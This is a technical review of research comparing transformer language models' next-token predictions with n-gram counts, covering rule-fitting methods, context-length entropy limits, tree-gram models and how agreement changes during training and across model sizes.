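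Longer matches helped much more in the infini-gram experiments on human text. That corpus was about 80 times larger than Nguyen's Wikipedia data and included licences, code and other text that repeats at length. TinyStories has only a tenth as much text as the Wikipedia corpus but is much more repetitive, and backoff kept improving slowly on it, from 52.7% at four tokens to 56.7% at seven.

### Contexts on which retrained models agree

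N-gram counts should describe a transformer's predictions best after phrases that are frequent in the training data. Nguyen tested this by training five copies of the TinyStories model on the same data in different orders. Each copy then made predictions after about 6,000 seven-token phrases from the training data, ranging from unique to very common. The input contained only the seven tokens of each phrase, so earlier text in a story could not affect the predictions.

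Predictions moved closer to the count-based ones as phrases became more common, but the relationship was loose except for the most common phrases. Among phrases that occurred only once, some predictions were very close to the count-based ones, while others shared almost no tokens with them.

Model variance, the average distance between two copies' predictions for a phrase, was a better guide. Where it was low, a rule based on some ending of the phrase usually described all five copies' predictions well, even if the phrase was rare. Nguyen calls this the approximation criterion. The full seven-token rule often fitted these rare phrases badly, and the fit improved once the search could use shorter endings. The transformers behaved as if they had backed off to a shorter phrase with more examples.

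High variance guarantees a poor fit for any single rule applied to all the copies, because if two copies' predictions are 0.6 apart, no distribution can be closer than 0.3 to both. Surprisingly, low variance was usually enough for a good fit. A transformer could have learned something stable that has nothing to do with phrase endings, in which case all five copies would make similar predictions but no rule would fit them.

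The pattern was nearly identical for about 6,800 six-token phrases from Wikipedia, and it also appeared for the 691 different tokens that open a story in TinyStories. These story openings are useful because only a start marker precedes them, so the transformer and the count-based rules had the same information during training. The frequency of the context or its last token was again a poor predictor of whether a rule would fit.

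Easy tokens probably account for some of this relationship. After "Once upon a", every copy predicts "time" and so does almost any rule, so the variance and distance are both small, but this reveals little about backoff. A stricter test would compare only contexts with several plausible continuations. The criterion also indicates whether some rule is likely to fit but not which one, and applying it requires several training runs. Nguyen treats the predictions with high variance as noise. That seems reasonable for a description meant to hold across copies, but each copy still makes a definite prediction in these contexts, and the criterion does not explain where that prediction comes from.

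Another experiment helps to explain why transformer predictions differ from n-gram counts even for very short contexts. Nguyen trained a second model with only one token of context, so it could learn only bigram statistics. Its predictions were much closer to the bigram counts than those of the normal model, which had nearly always received each token within a longer text during training. For rare tokens, both models' predictions were far from the counts, apparently because the transformers had not learned the statistics well. Better training methods might reduce this problem.

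### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

If the set of rules is large enough, one of them will match whatever the transformer predicts. Nguyen gives the extreme example of a set with one rule for each token in the vocabulary, where each rule assigns its own token a probability of 1. Some rule in this set always has the same top prediction as the transformer, so agreement would be 100% but uninformative.

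As a control, Nguyen looks at distance as well as agreement. If a transformer splits its probability evenly between two words, a rule that puts all its probability on one of them is still 0.5 away, so these crude rules should have large distances. For the real rule sets, the average distance on TinyStories fell from 0.466 for backoff to 0.274 for all patterns, while agreement rose. Nguyen takes this as evidence that the larger sets approximate the transformer better.

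The fall in distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding rules to a set can never increase the smallest distance in it, even if the new rules are useless. The size of the fall is what matters, and the one-token rules provide a benchmark for it. The distance from a one-token rule to the transformer is 1 minus the probability that the transformer gives the rule's token, so the best one-token rule is off by 1 minus the transformer's top probability. If the transformer is about as confident as it is accurate, which is roughly true of models trained only to predict text, this distance averages about 0.30 on TinyStories and 0.45 on Wikipedia.

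The full set of patterns (0.274 and 0.388) does better than the benchmark, a set of rules that contains no information about language, but not by a wide margin on TinyStories. The endings (0.381 and 0.483) do worse than the benchmark on both corpora. The benchmark has more than 32,000 rules and the full set of patterns has several hundred, so the patterns achieve their smaller distance with far less choice. The control rules out the possibility that the high agreement comes only from crude guesses at the top token, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the counts and how much from the freedom to choose a rule.

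Choosing one rule out of several hundred can convey more than 8 bits of information. The transformer's loss on TinyStories corresponds to only about 1.6 bits of uncertainty per token, so in principle the choice of rule could convey the transformer's prediction several times over. In practice, many rules make nearly the same prediction, so the choice conveys much less than 8 bits. But because the search uses the transformer's prediction to select the rule, the choice can still convey a lot about that prediction.

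In Nguyen's worked examples, some rules fit for no obvious reason. A Wikipedia article about swallows contains the phrase "the front toes are partially joined at the base". After "joined", the transformer's top prediction was "at", which was correct. The best-fitting rule kept "and" from seven tokens back, kept "partially", and replaced "joined" with a wildcard. Taken literally, this would mean that the prediction did not depend on the word after "partially", but it seems unlikely that the transformer would have made the same prediction after "partially eaten".

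Other rules rest on almost no data. For the token after "premiered on CMT on February 15", the best-fitting rule was a pattern that matched only one place in 4.4 billion tokens. A rule with one match puts all its probability on one token, like the rules in Nguyen's extreme case. This does no harm here because a comma is the obvious continuation, but it shows that the full set contains many such rules, all drawn from plausible text.

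Three further controls would help. The first is to run the same search with patterns from an unrelated context and see how often the best of several hundred agrees with the transformer by luck. The second is to choose the rule using one copy of the transformer and measure agreement with another, which would remove any agreement that came from quirks of the first copy. The third is to replace the tokens that a rule drops or treats as wildcards. If the rule correctly describes how the transformer uses its context, the transformer's prediction should hardly change.

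### Describing and explaining

Nguyen claims only to describe the transformer's predictions. The paper separates the form of a prediction (which calculation on the training data would give roughly this result) from its selection (why this calculation applies here and not another). Nguyen hoped that each prediction might have a simple form even if the selection is complex. This leaves selection unexplained, which is most of the difficulty. Deciding whether the word "tired" matters in a particular sentence may require most of what people mean by understanding the text.

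Later papers have not always distinguished between finding a rule that matches a prediction and showing that the model uses that rule. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) accurately reports that, for a given prediction, a rule with the same top token can be constructed up to 68–79% of the time. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, cite the same result in their introduction as showing that transformers may rely on n-gram rules in natural language. A rule fitted afterwards cannot establish that the transformer relies on it. *Selective Induction Heads* also notes that how the rules are selected remains unexplained.

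An explanation needs a method that picks the right rule in advance, from the context and the counts alone. Backoff picks its rule this way, so its 56.7% and 43.9% are the figures to beat. These baselines are not very demanding, because raw backoff performs poorly and Nguyen left out the smoothed n-gram models that engineers developed to improve on it. The figures for the best-fitting rule show roughly how much a better method of choosing among these rules could gain. If such a method reached 75% on TinyStories, the rules would be a serious candidate for how transformers use recent context, but if it reached only 60%, most of the headline agreement would come from searching for the best-fitting rule.

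Nguyen does not expect rules about individual tokens to be enough for the most capable models. A request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, for example, has too little in common with any stored phrase for such rules to apply. Nguyen speculates that large models might apply similar rules to categories of words instead. *Beyond Self-Attention*, a blog study of a small transformer, similarly proposes that each layer matches the prompt to a class of strings from the training text and outputs roughly the distribution of what followed them. Rules based on classes could describe predictions much better than exact patterns do, but they would be harder to test because someone has to specify the classes without looking at the predictions they are supposed to explain.

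### Methods that fix the rule in advance

Attempts to extract readable rules from neural networks are much older than transformers. Clayton McMillan, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky published one in 1991, and in 2005 Henrik Jacobsson reviewed the work on recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Speech recognition gave researchers a practical reason to approximate neural networks with n-gram tables, which are much faster to query. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) describes sampling sentences from a network and fitting the n-gram model whose probabilities are closest to the network's. *Investigation on N-gram Approximated RNNLMs for Recognition of Morphologically Rich Speech* (2019) had a recurrent network generate 100 million words and counted phrases in the output. These methods produce one table for all contexts, so they cannot adjust the rule to each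 prediction.

Converting a transformer into an n-gram model loses much of its predictive accuracy. In *On the N-gram Approximation of Pre-trained Language Models*, Krishnan, Alabi and Klakow (2023) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, further on text from a narrow domain, such as calls about flights or air traffic control. They then had it generate 100 times as much text as the domain's training set and built a smoothed trigram model from counts of the generated text. On six of eight datasets, the trigram model's perplexity was 1.9 to 3.1 times GPT-2's. On the other two, sports and food ordering, it was only about 5% higher, but the GPT-2 figures for those datasets are identical to figures the paper gives elsewhere for a trigram model, so they may be a copying error. Filling the trigram table directly with GPT-2's probabilities worked even less well. The trigram model's short context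 accounts for part of the loss.

Earlier language models also used rules with gaps, and their developers had to decide in advance how to combine them. *Multinomial Loss on Held-out Data for the Sparse Non-negative Matrix Language Model* (2015) illustrates such a rule with "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". To predict "dog", the rule uses "brown", skips two words and uses "over the lazy". In Nguyen's terms, this is a pattern with two wildcards. Ordinary n-grams can be ordered from long to short, so a backoff rule can move to the next shorter one. Patterns with gaps are harder to order because it is unclear, for example, whether "brown _ _ over the lazy" should outrank "jumps over the lazy".

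The solution was to learn a weight for each pattern from data and combine them all. Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba (2014), in *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation*, found that such a model matched the best recurrent networks of the time on a standard benchmark of a billion words. Without patterns that contain gaps, it was slightly worse than a well-smoothed n-gram model. The models were predicting human text, and transformers did not yet exist. Still, the result shows that patterns with gaps help prediction even when nobody picks them after the fact, which makes it more plausible that some of Nguyen's gain from wildcards is real. A natural next step would be to fit the same kind of weights to a transformer's predictions and check them on new text.

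In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) built an interpretable predictor that first searches for the longest match to the end of the context, both in a large corpus and earlier in the prompt. If the longer match exceeds eight or nine tokens, the model predicts from what followed it, using the prompt if the two matches are equally long. Otherwise, it finds similar passages in the prompt and weights the token after each by the passage's similarity. They published a later version as *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025).

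Using the Pile's training text as its corpus, the 2024 version was 50.3% accurate on the Pile's validation text, compared with 49.2% for the ∞-gram model alone and 64.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. On general web pages, it was 38.0% accurate, slightly below the ∞-gram model's 39.3% and far below Llama-2's 57.1%, so the fixed order of preference can also lead to bad choices. Kim and colleagues did not report top-1 agreement between their model and Llama-2.

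The model is also less transparent than its name suggests. A user can see which earlier passages produced a prediction, but a neural network determines which passages are relevant. This network is a small transformer with three or four layers, trained to match a larger language model's measure of similarity, in which two passages are similar if the larger model would continue them in similar ways.

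D'Angelo and colleagues studied how a transformer could learn to select the right rule on its own. In their artificial language, each token depends on a single earlier token, at a distance that is fixed within a sequence but varies between sequences. The transformer is not told the distance. If it is two, the right rule keeps the second-to-last token and replaces the last one with a wildcard.

They worked out by hand how a transformer with three attention layers could do this. The first layer calculates how likely each token would be if it depended on the token one place back, two places back and so on. The second averages these scores over the whole sequence. The third predicts mainly from the token at the distance with the highest average score. Transformers that learned the task from examples performed as well as this design and showed the same attention patterns. Attention-only models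 with two layers could not solve the task.

The same idea could be used to choose a pattern in advance for real text, by scoring every pattern on the tokens that have already appeared and using the one that scored best. This would probably work less well than in the artificial language, where one rule holds for an entire sequence, because the best-fitting rule in Nguyen's examples changes from one token to the next.

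Looking for a single rule may also be a mistake, because attention can combine many matches at once. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can do so in a way that resembles the smoothing of classical n-gram models. The construction compares the current context with every earlier context in the prompt, position by position, and gives each earlier context a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens, which do not have to be adjacent.

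Suppose that the toy corpus is the prompt, the context is "cat sat on the", and each matching word doubles the weight. The exact match in the first sentence has four matching words, so "mat" gets a weight of 16. "Dog sat on the" and "cat slept on the" have three matching words each, so "rug" gets 8 + 8 = 16. The two words tie, whereas backoff would give all the probability to "mat". The proof shows that a transformer can combine prompt n-grams this way, which is not evidence that trained models do the same with corpus n-grams. If they do, the best single rule would be a poor approximation in many contexts, and letting several rules contribute to one prediction would remove some of the distance that Nguyen found.

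## How much the last few tokens can determine

In Nguyen's Wikipedia experiment, backoff's agreement with the transformer levelled off at about four tokens of context. This may be because earlier tokens add little information, or because they add a lot that phrase counts cannot capture, since long phrases are too rare. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how well the best possible predictor could do with only the last few tokens.

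### The limit for any predictor

Suppose that a predictor knows the true probability of every continuation but sees only the last n−1 tokens. It will still be uncertain about the next token, and conditional entropy measures how uncertain it is on average:

Hₙ = average of −log P(next token | last n−1 tokens)

This is the loss formula with true probabilities in place of a model's, so no predictor with the same window can have a lower average loss. (The definition treats text as random draws from a fixed source, which is an idealisation.)

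If the four-sentence toy corpus is the complete language, the word after "the" is "cat" 3/8 of the time, "dog" and "rug" 2/8 each, and "mat" 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.91 bits. A predictor that also sees what comes before "the" has less uncertainty. Four of the eight occurrences of "the" open a sentence, where "cat" and "dog" are equally likely, so 1 bit remains. Three follow "on", which leaves 0.92 bits, and one follows "chased", which leaves none. The weighted average is 0.84 bits, less than half the original entropy.

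An extra token of context can never raise the average entropy of the next token, because a prediction doesn't have to use it. Single predictions can still become harder. "States" is a good guess after "United", but many words could follow "Manchester United".

### Why counts run out first

The toy calculation works because its corpus is the whole language. A real corpus is only a sample, and most long phrases in it occur once. Raw counts then give the one token that followed such a phrase a probability of 1, which is often wrong, as the ∞-gram model's sparse estimates showed.

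With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token strings. Meta trained its Llama 3.2 model on up to 9 trillion tokens, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). Even if every five-token string in that data were different, the data would cover only about one in 35 billion of the possible strings.

Most of those possible strings are gibberish, so a fairer measure is how often real text contains a new phrase. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that 6% of the two-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia text, and 31% of the three-word sequences, never occurred in the training articles. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) found in *What's in a Tree?* that even in 529 million tokens of children's stories from TinyStories, 60% of eight-token sequences occur only once. Larger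 corpora allow longer matches, but even in the Pile the ∞-gram model's typical match was only six tokens long.

In the worst case, each extra token of context multiplies the data needed for n-gram counts by the vocabulary size. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that no efficient algorithm can avoid this exponential growth for some artificial sources, given a plausible assumption from complexity theory. Natural language is not necessarily such a source.

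### Two meanings of "n-gram model"

Researchers use "n-gram model" both for a predictor that looks up phrase counts and for any predictor that uses only the last n−1 tokens. A transformer with a short window is an n-gram model in the second sense, even though it contains no counts. Nguyen's transformer with one token of context was a bigram model in that sense, but its predictions for rare tokens were far from the bigram counts.

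Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, trained a recurrent network whose input was only the last n−1 words. On a benchmark of a billion words, it had no significant advantage over classic n-gram models when the context was short. It became effective beyond n = 5, and at about n = 13 it could match a recurrent network with no limit on its context, depending on the task and the amount of data. Recurrent networks may not have made much use of distant text even without a limit, so n = 13 is not an estimate of how much context a transformer can use.

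The claim that a language model is "just a Markov chain" uses the term in its broad sense. A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. If the state is everything in the model's window, any language model with a fixed window is a Markov chain, as Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. With a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, one for each sequence of one to three tokens. From the state 011, the chain drops the oldest digit and moves to 110 or 111. Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer on a sequence of 40 digits and recovered its full table of transitions by prompting it with each of the 14 states.

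The proof is correct, but it holds however the model calculates its probabilities, so it isn't evidence that the model counts. For GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, the table would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, while the model trained on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. Almost none of the full-length contexts appear in the training data, so the model must fill in nearly the whole table by generalising from other contexts.

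In the online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), Cosma Shalizi calls language models finite-order Markov models, but adds that people have experimented with such models for a very long time and nobody got results close to today's. The difference must lie in how the network shares information between contexts.

Shalizi also gives an example of a simple rule that no finite window can capture exactly. In the "even process", 0s and 1s come at random, except that 1s always come in runs of even length. A predictor needs only one bit of memory, to track whether the current run of 1s is odd or even so far. A predictor with a fixed window can't determine this when the window contains only 1s. Longer windows make such failures rarer, but a table needs a separate entry for each context.

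### How fast the uncertainty falls

Counts cannot measure the entropy for long contexts, so Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated it with neural networks in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They trained transformers from scratch on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the loss separately for each context length. The loss cannot be lower than the entropy, so each measurement is an upper bound on the entropy at that length.

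With more training data, the losses for short contexts settled towards a limit. Different types of transformer approached the same limit, as did Mamba, a network that works without attention. This suggests that the limit belongs to the text, although all the networks could share a weakness. (Cagnetta and colleagues also list an ∞-gram model among those that agree. That can probably hold only for very short contexts, given how the ∞-gram model performs in the comparison with tree-grams below.)

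The estimated entropy follows a power law in the number of context tokens, k. It is roughly proportional to k^−0.325 on TinyStories and k^−0.265 on WikiText, so each doubling of the context removes about 20% of the remaining uncertainty on TinyStories and 17% on WikiText. Going from one token to sixteen, the longest context in the fit, removes about 60% on TinyStories. The WikiText exponent is much less certain because the losses had clearly settled at only the first three context lengths, and the fit uses only those.

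TinyStories text keeps getting more predictable as the context grows, well past the length at which counts become scarce. This favours the second explanation for why backoff levels off, that long phrases contain information but are too rare to count. The direct evidence for Wikipedia is more limited.

Cagnetta and colleagues also have a theory of how networks learn to use long contexts even though long phrases rarely repeat. A network can start using a token k places back once it has enough data to detect that tokens at that distance are correlated, without seeing repeated examples of the entire phrase. The correlations weaken roughly as k^−0.9, while the noise in measuring them shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Doubling the usable distance therefore takes about three and a half times as much data, whereas counting phrases just one token longer can take thousands of times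 as much.

The theory also predicts how quickly the loss falls as the training data grow, and its predictions agreed with the measured rates on both corpora. The usable distance in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, so the theory remains untested at the scale of commercial models.

### Tree-grams

Das and colleagues built the tree-gram, a new kind of n-gram model in the broad sense, and compared it with counts and with transformers. A tree-gram first turns each token in its window into a list of numbers, as a transformer does. It then merges adjacent lists in pairs by multiplying them number by number and passing the result through learned weights and a small neural network, which produces one list for the pair. Repeating the merge produces lists that cover longer stretches of the context. Some lists move up a layer without a partner, so a window of eight positions shrinks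 to five, then three, then two. The model then carries the information back down to the last position, where it produces the next-token probabilities.

A tree-gram can't use anything outside its window, but, like a transformer, it stores no counts and can make a reasonable prediction after an unfamiliar phrase.

The main comparison used 529 million tokens of TinyStories and windows of up to n = 32:

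| Model | Loss on TinyStories as n grows |
|---|---|
| Raw and smoothed counts (tested up to n = 8) | match tree-grams at small n, then fall behind |
| ∞-gram model, mixed with single-token frequencies | improves up to n = 4, then worsens and levels off |
| Simple neural network with a fixed window | improves up to n = 16, worse at n = 32, always behind tree-grams |
| Tree-gram | improves throughout, matches the estimated entropy up to about n = 8 |
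| Deep transformers | ahead of tree-grams beyond about n = 8 |

With only two or three tokens of context, n-gram counts therefore predict these stories almost as well as any method has, and a transformer limited to the same context would improve on them little. With seven tokens of context, exact phrases are too rare for their counts to be reliable, but a model that shares weights between phrases can still reach the estimated limit.

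The "estimated entropy" in this comparison comes from the losses of well-trained deep networks, following the method of Cagnetta and colleagues. A model that matches it predicts as well as the best transformers, but the true entropy could be somewhat lower. Those networks also trained on about six times as many tokens as the tree-grams, which may account for some of their lead.

Das and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which both kinds of model had the same parameter count, context and number of training steps. Tree-grams did better than shallow transformers up to about n = 8, but deeper transformers did better than tree-grams at longer contexts. At n = 32, both models see the same 31 tokens, so the transformer's advantage must come from using them better. The gap narrowed steadily as the tree-gram's lists of numbers became longer, and Das and colleagues suggest that better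 training methods for tree-grams might narrow it further.

They repeated the first comparison on 130 million tokens of WikiText and about a billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and again found tree-grams competitive with deep transformers. These tests are weaker because they used a single type of deep transformer as a proxy for the entropy. They also reused tree-gram settings chosen for TinyStories, which may have worsened the tree-grams' predictions.

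### Beyond a few dozen tokens

Shannon thought that uncertainty about the next character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues used four language models and found that in web text it kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, or some 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. In poetry it seemed to reach a plateau, at a higher level of uncertainty.

A slow decline over thousands of tokens can occur without each prediction depending on a particular distant word, because a longer context also gives a better idea of the topic and style, which helps a little with many predictions. Scheibner and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, but point out that it would require very little uncertainty to remain once the topic and style were known. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) instead attributes the slow decline to uncertainty about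 the grammar behind the text, which a longer context reduces.

Sharan and colleagues proved that if the past of a text carries I bits of information about its future, the best predictor with ℓ tokens of context has an average loss at most I/ℓ bits above that of a predictor with unlimited context. This is because every badly predicted token reveals something about the earlier text, and there are only I bits to reveal. With I = 20, for example, 100 tokens would be enough to come within 0.2 bits.

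For natural language, the theorem may guarantee nothing. If the entropy kept falling along the power law that Cagnetta and colleagues measured, *I* would grow without limit as texts became longer. Nobody knows whether the entropy keeps falling this way. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the measured pattern could be an effect of limited text length.

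Averages can also hide the tokens for which distant context matters most. Sharan and colleagues warn that a model can have a low average error by predicting easy words well while failing to follow a story. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied individual tokens that a language model predicted correctly and confidently from the full context, using documents such as government reports and book chapters. For each token, they looked for the shortest recent context that gave the same result. The last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for 75–80% of these tokens.

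Vakilian and colleagues see the success of n-gram models as indirect support for this finding. But their shortest window was 32 tokens, far longer than most phrases that recur in a corpus, so the experiment cannot show how many predictions would stay the same with only four or seven tokens. It also excludes tokens that were hard for the model to predict. The context generally had to be longer to reproduce the model's probabilities and not just its top prediction.

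## Agreement during training and across model sizes

Most of the comparisons so far used models that had finished training. Researchers can also save copies, called checkpoints, of a network as it trains and compare each one with n-gram counts. The match is closest very early in training, when a model predicts little more than common words. It then weakens, and for short phrases it weakens more in larger models.

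### Single words first, then longer phrases

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a small GPT-2 model five times on the same 5.1 billion tokens of web text and had the checkpoints continue short passages. After 100 of a million training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps they strung together common phrases, such as "a few of the first of the same of the world's", and 86.5% of the continuations contained "of the first". After 10,000 steps a model could continue "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life". (The group sampled at a low temperature, which exaggerates a model's favourite continuations.)

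They also calculated surprisal, the loss on a single token, for a million tokens of new text, and correlated every checkpoint's values with those of n-gram models of the training data. The correlation with single-token frequencies peaked at around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens of training. The correlations with bigrams, trigrams, 4-grams and 5-grams peaked later, in that order.

Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Fei-Fei Li described a similar progression in recurrent networks in 2016. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found its first two stages in two recurrent networks and two transformers. They compared whole distributions, which let them test whether a model early in training resembles a frequency table only because both are partly right about the text.

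During training, all four networks approached the single-token frequencies and later moved away from them, while their predictions of the text kept improving. One of the recurrent networks, for example, started by giving the word "lollipop" a probability of about 1 in 30,000, close to an even guess over the whole vocabulary. The word is rarer than that in the corpus, and the network then lowered the probability towards the word's frequency, so for a while it predicted "lollipop" worse than chance.

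The bigram stage needs a similar check, because any model that favours common words will look somewhat like a bigram model. Chang and Bergen found that the networks kept approaching the bigram distribution after they had started to move away from single-token frequencies, so there was a separate bigram stage. Such a stage is less expected in transformers than in recurrent networks, which read tokens in sequence. The two transformers began training with random position representations, so nothing in their design favoured the neighbouring token. Chang and Bergen suggest that models learn single-token frequencies before bigrams because of the prediction task itself.

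Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, offer a mathematical reason why networks learn simple statistics first. They write a network's average loss as a sum of terms, each the product of a statistic of the data and the network's sensitivity to it. The statistics range from simple averages to correlations between pairs, triples and so on. For text, they prove that these statistics are n-gram frequencies, including those of patterns with gaps. If the sensitivities are well behaved at the start of training, the higher-order terms contribute little to the loss, so the network can reduce its loss most by using the simple statistics. Belrose and colleagues present this argument as an intuition, not a proof. The number of examples probably matters too, since every token in the corpus provides evidence about word frequencies, but only a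 few provide evidence about what follows "lollipop".

In one experiment, researchers generated text from n-gram models of the Pile and measured Pythia's loss on that text. Pythia is a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same corpus. The best predictor of text from a bigram model is that model itself, so a low loss means that Pythia's predictions are close to the bigram model's. The loss reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict the longer patterns of real sentences.

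After that, the loss on bigram text fell again, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to in-context learning, the ability to pick up regularities from the prompt. In the 12-billion-parameter model, early checkpoints predicted all positions in a sequence about equally well, while later ones did better towards the end, where they had seen more of the text. This evidence is correlational, but a mature model's low loss on bigram text may come from n-grams in the prompt rather than those in the training corpus.

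### A regression on three simple predictors

The largest study of agreement during training is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, by James Michaelov, Roger Levy and Benjamin Bergen. It covers 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models of every size, replications of GPT-2, and small models of two other kinds, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network).

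The test words came from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The researchers took one word from each sentence, always the fifth or later, and gave the models only the part of the sentence before it. They removed every sentence that occurred in the models' training data. The words themselves do occur there, and so, presumably, do many of the short phrases around them. For each checkpoint, they then fitted an equation to about 78,000 words:

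log P(model) ≈ a + b₁ × log word frequency + b₂ × log 5-gram score + b₃ × similarity

The 5-gram score comes from stupid backoff. Similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it. The researchers calculated it by comparing the word's vector, a published list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the average vector for its context. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the same for all words at a given checkpoint, so this method, unlike the search for a best-fitting rule, cannot be adjusted for each prediction. The equation fitted a second set of about 39,000 words almost as well.

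The weights went through three phases in every model:

| Phase | Weight of word frequency | Weight of 5-gram score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises sharply from about zero | dips slightly below zero | climbs to a peak of 86–98%, depending on the model |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply | falls sharply |
| 3 | changes slowly | changes slowly | levels off in smaller models, stays above 50% in all |

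Similarity gained a positive weight in the first phase and kept it throughout training.

The 98% figure, which also appears in the paper's abstract, is the highest fit that any model reached during training and does not describe finished models. It occurs when the weight of word frequency peaks, which in Pythia is within the first 1% of training. A model at that stage mostly predicts common words whatever the context, so an equation that includes word frequency is almost certain to fit it well. The fit dropped as the models learned to use context. It stabilised in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and fell furthest in the largest ones, while they were improving on standard tests of language ability. Apart from the first 32 to 128 steps, the fit never went below 50%.

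Half is still a lot to explain with three numbers per word, but the test conditions favoured the equation, and the fit could well be lower in ordinary documents. The models saw at most one sentence, so they could not use the topic of a document or anything mentioned a paragraph earlier. The researchers also left out sentences with a capital letter after the first word. This removes most names, which are often hard to predict from the last few words.

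Word frequency, 5-grams and similarity leave about half of the variance unexplained, but independently trained models probably share most of that half. Chang and colleagues' five GPT-2 runs correlated with one another at more than 0.95 from about step 1,000 on, so one run explains over 90% of the variance in another. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found correlations of at least 0.93 from step 80 on between the small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models they trained.

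Taking the counts from a corpus other than the model's own training corpus made little difference. In the infini-gram results, by contrast, text from models trained on the Pile matched counts from the Pile more closely than Llama-2's text did. Word frequencies and common short phrases are probably much the same in any large English corpus, while long repeated passages differ from one corpus to another.

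The evidence that all kinds of network go through the same phases is weaker than the number of checkpoints suggests. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Their results show that the early phases are not specific to transformers, but not whether large or fully trained Mamba and RWKV models follow the same pattern.

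### Correlation without a shared method

Predictions from models that work in completely different ways still correlate, because some words are easier to predict than others. This effect alone can be large. Suppose every word has a true log-probability, and two predictors estimate it with errors that are independent of each other and of the true values. If the variance of the true values is three times that of each predictor's errors, their correlation is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. One predictor then explains 0.75², or 56%, of the variance in the other, solely because both estimate the same true values.

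A fit of just over 50% therefore cannot show that a trained model relies on phrase counts. Shared mistakes would be better evidence. If a network lowers the probability of "lollipop" to match its frequency and predicts the word worse as a result, the resemblance can't be explained by both methods predicting the same text. The regression doesn't provide this evidence for the later phases, when the 5-gram score becomes a better predictor of the model's behavior while the model gets better at predicting text.

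Michaelov, Levy and Bergen conclude that the models give common words more probability than the 5-gram score warrants, because word frequency kept a positive weight to the end of training even with the 5-gram score in the equation. This extra weight need not be a bias. Interpolated n-gram models also give weight to word frequency, to make up for unreliable counts of longer phrases, and any model that predicts text well would tend to look as if it did the same.

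### Short contexts and overfitting

Nguyen measured how far a transformer's predictions were from those of the best-fitting n-gram rule as it trained on TinyStories, using different limits on the rules' context length. For rules limited to four tokens or fewer, the distance shrank at first and later grew. For rules that could use six or seven tokens, it was still shrinking at the end of training.

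The rules that fitted best still became better at predicting the stories, or at least no worse, even while the transformer was moving away from all the short rules. Nguyen explains this by picturing the rules as a mesh in the space of possible predictions. As the transformer moves through this space, the nearest point on the mesh can keep changing even if the transformer gets no closer to the mesh. The choice of rule for each context improved, although no rule came closer to describing the transformer exactly.

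This work also led to a test for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text at the expense of its predictions for new text. Developers normally detect overfitting by checking whether the loss rises on text kept out of training. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ten passes through TinyStories, enough to make it overfit, and measured its loss when it was given only the last few tokens. With two to seven tokens, its losses on training stories and new stories stayed close together, and both eventually rose.

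Nguyen proposes that the network uses its capacity to memorise whole stories and loses some of what it had learned about short phrases. The same short phrases occur in old and new stories, so the loss rises on both. A developer could therefore check the model on short pieces of the training text and stop when the loss starts to rise, without setting any text aside.

The test is sensible and easy to run, but the evidence for it comes from one overfitted model and one very repetitive corpus. It might also flag overfitting where there is none. Pythia's loss on text generated by a bigram model rose for a while after less than 1% of its training, far too early for overfitting to be the cause. That text was artificial, and results might differ for real phrases, but a model that learns to use longer context can evidently get worse at very short patterns without overfitting.

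### Larger models and shorter phrases

In the three-predictor regressions, larger models ended up with a lower weight on word frequency and a higher weight on the 5-gram score. Their plain correlations with longer n-grams were about the same as small models', but their correlations with single words and bigrams fell further. Jacobs and Grobol (2026) found in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* that agreement with 5-gram scores can also decline as models get larger.

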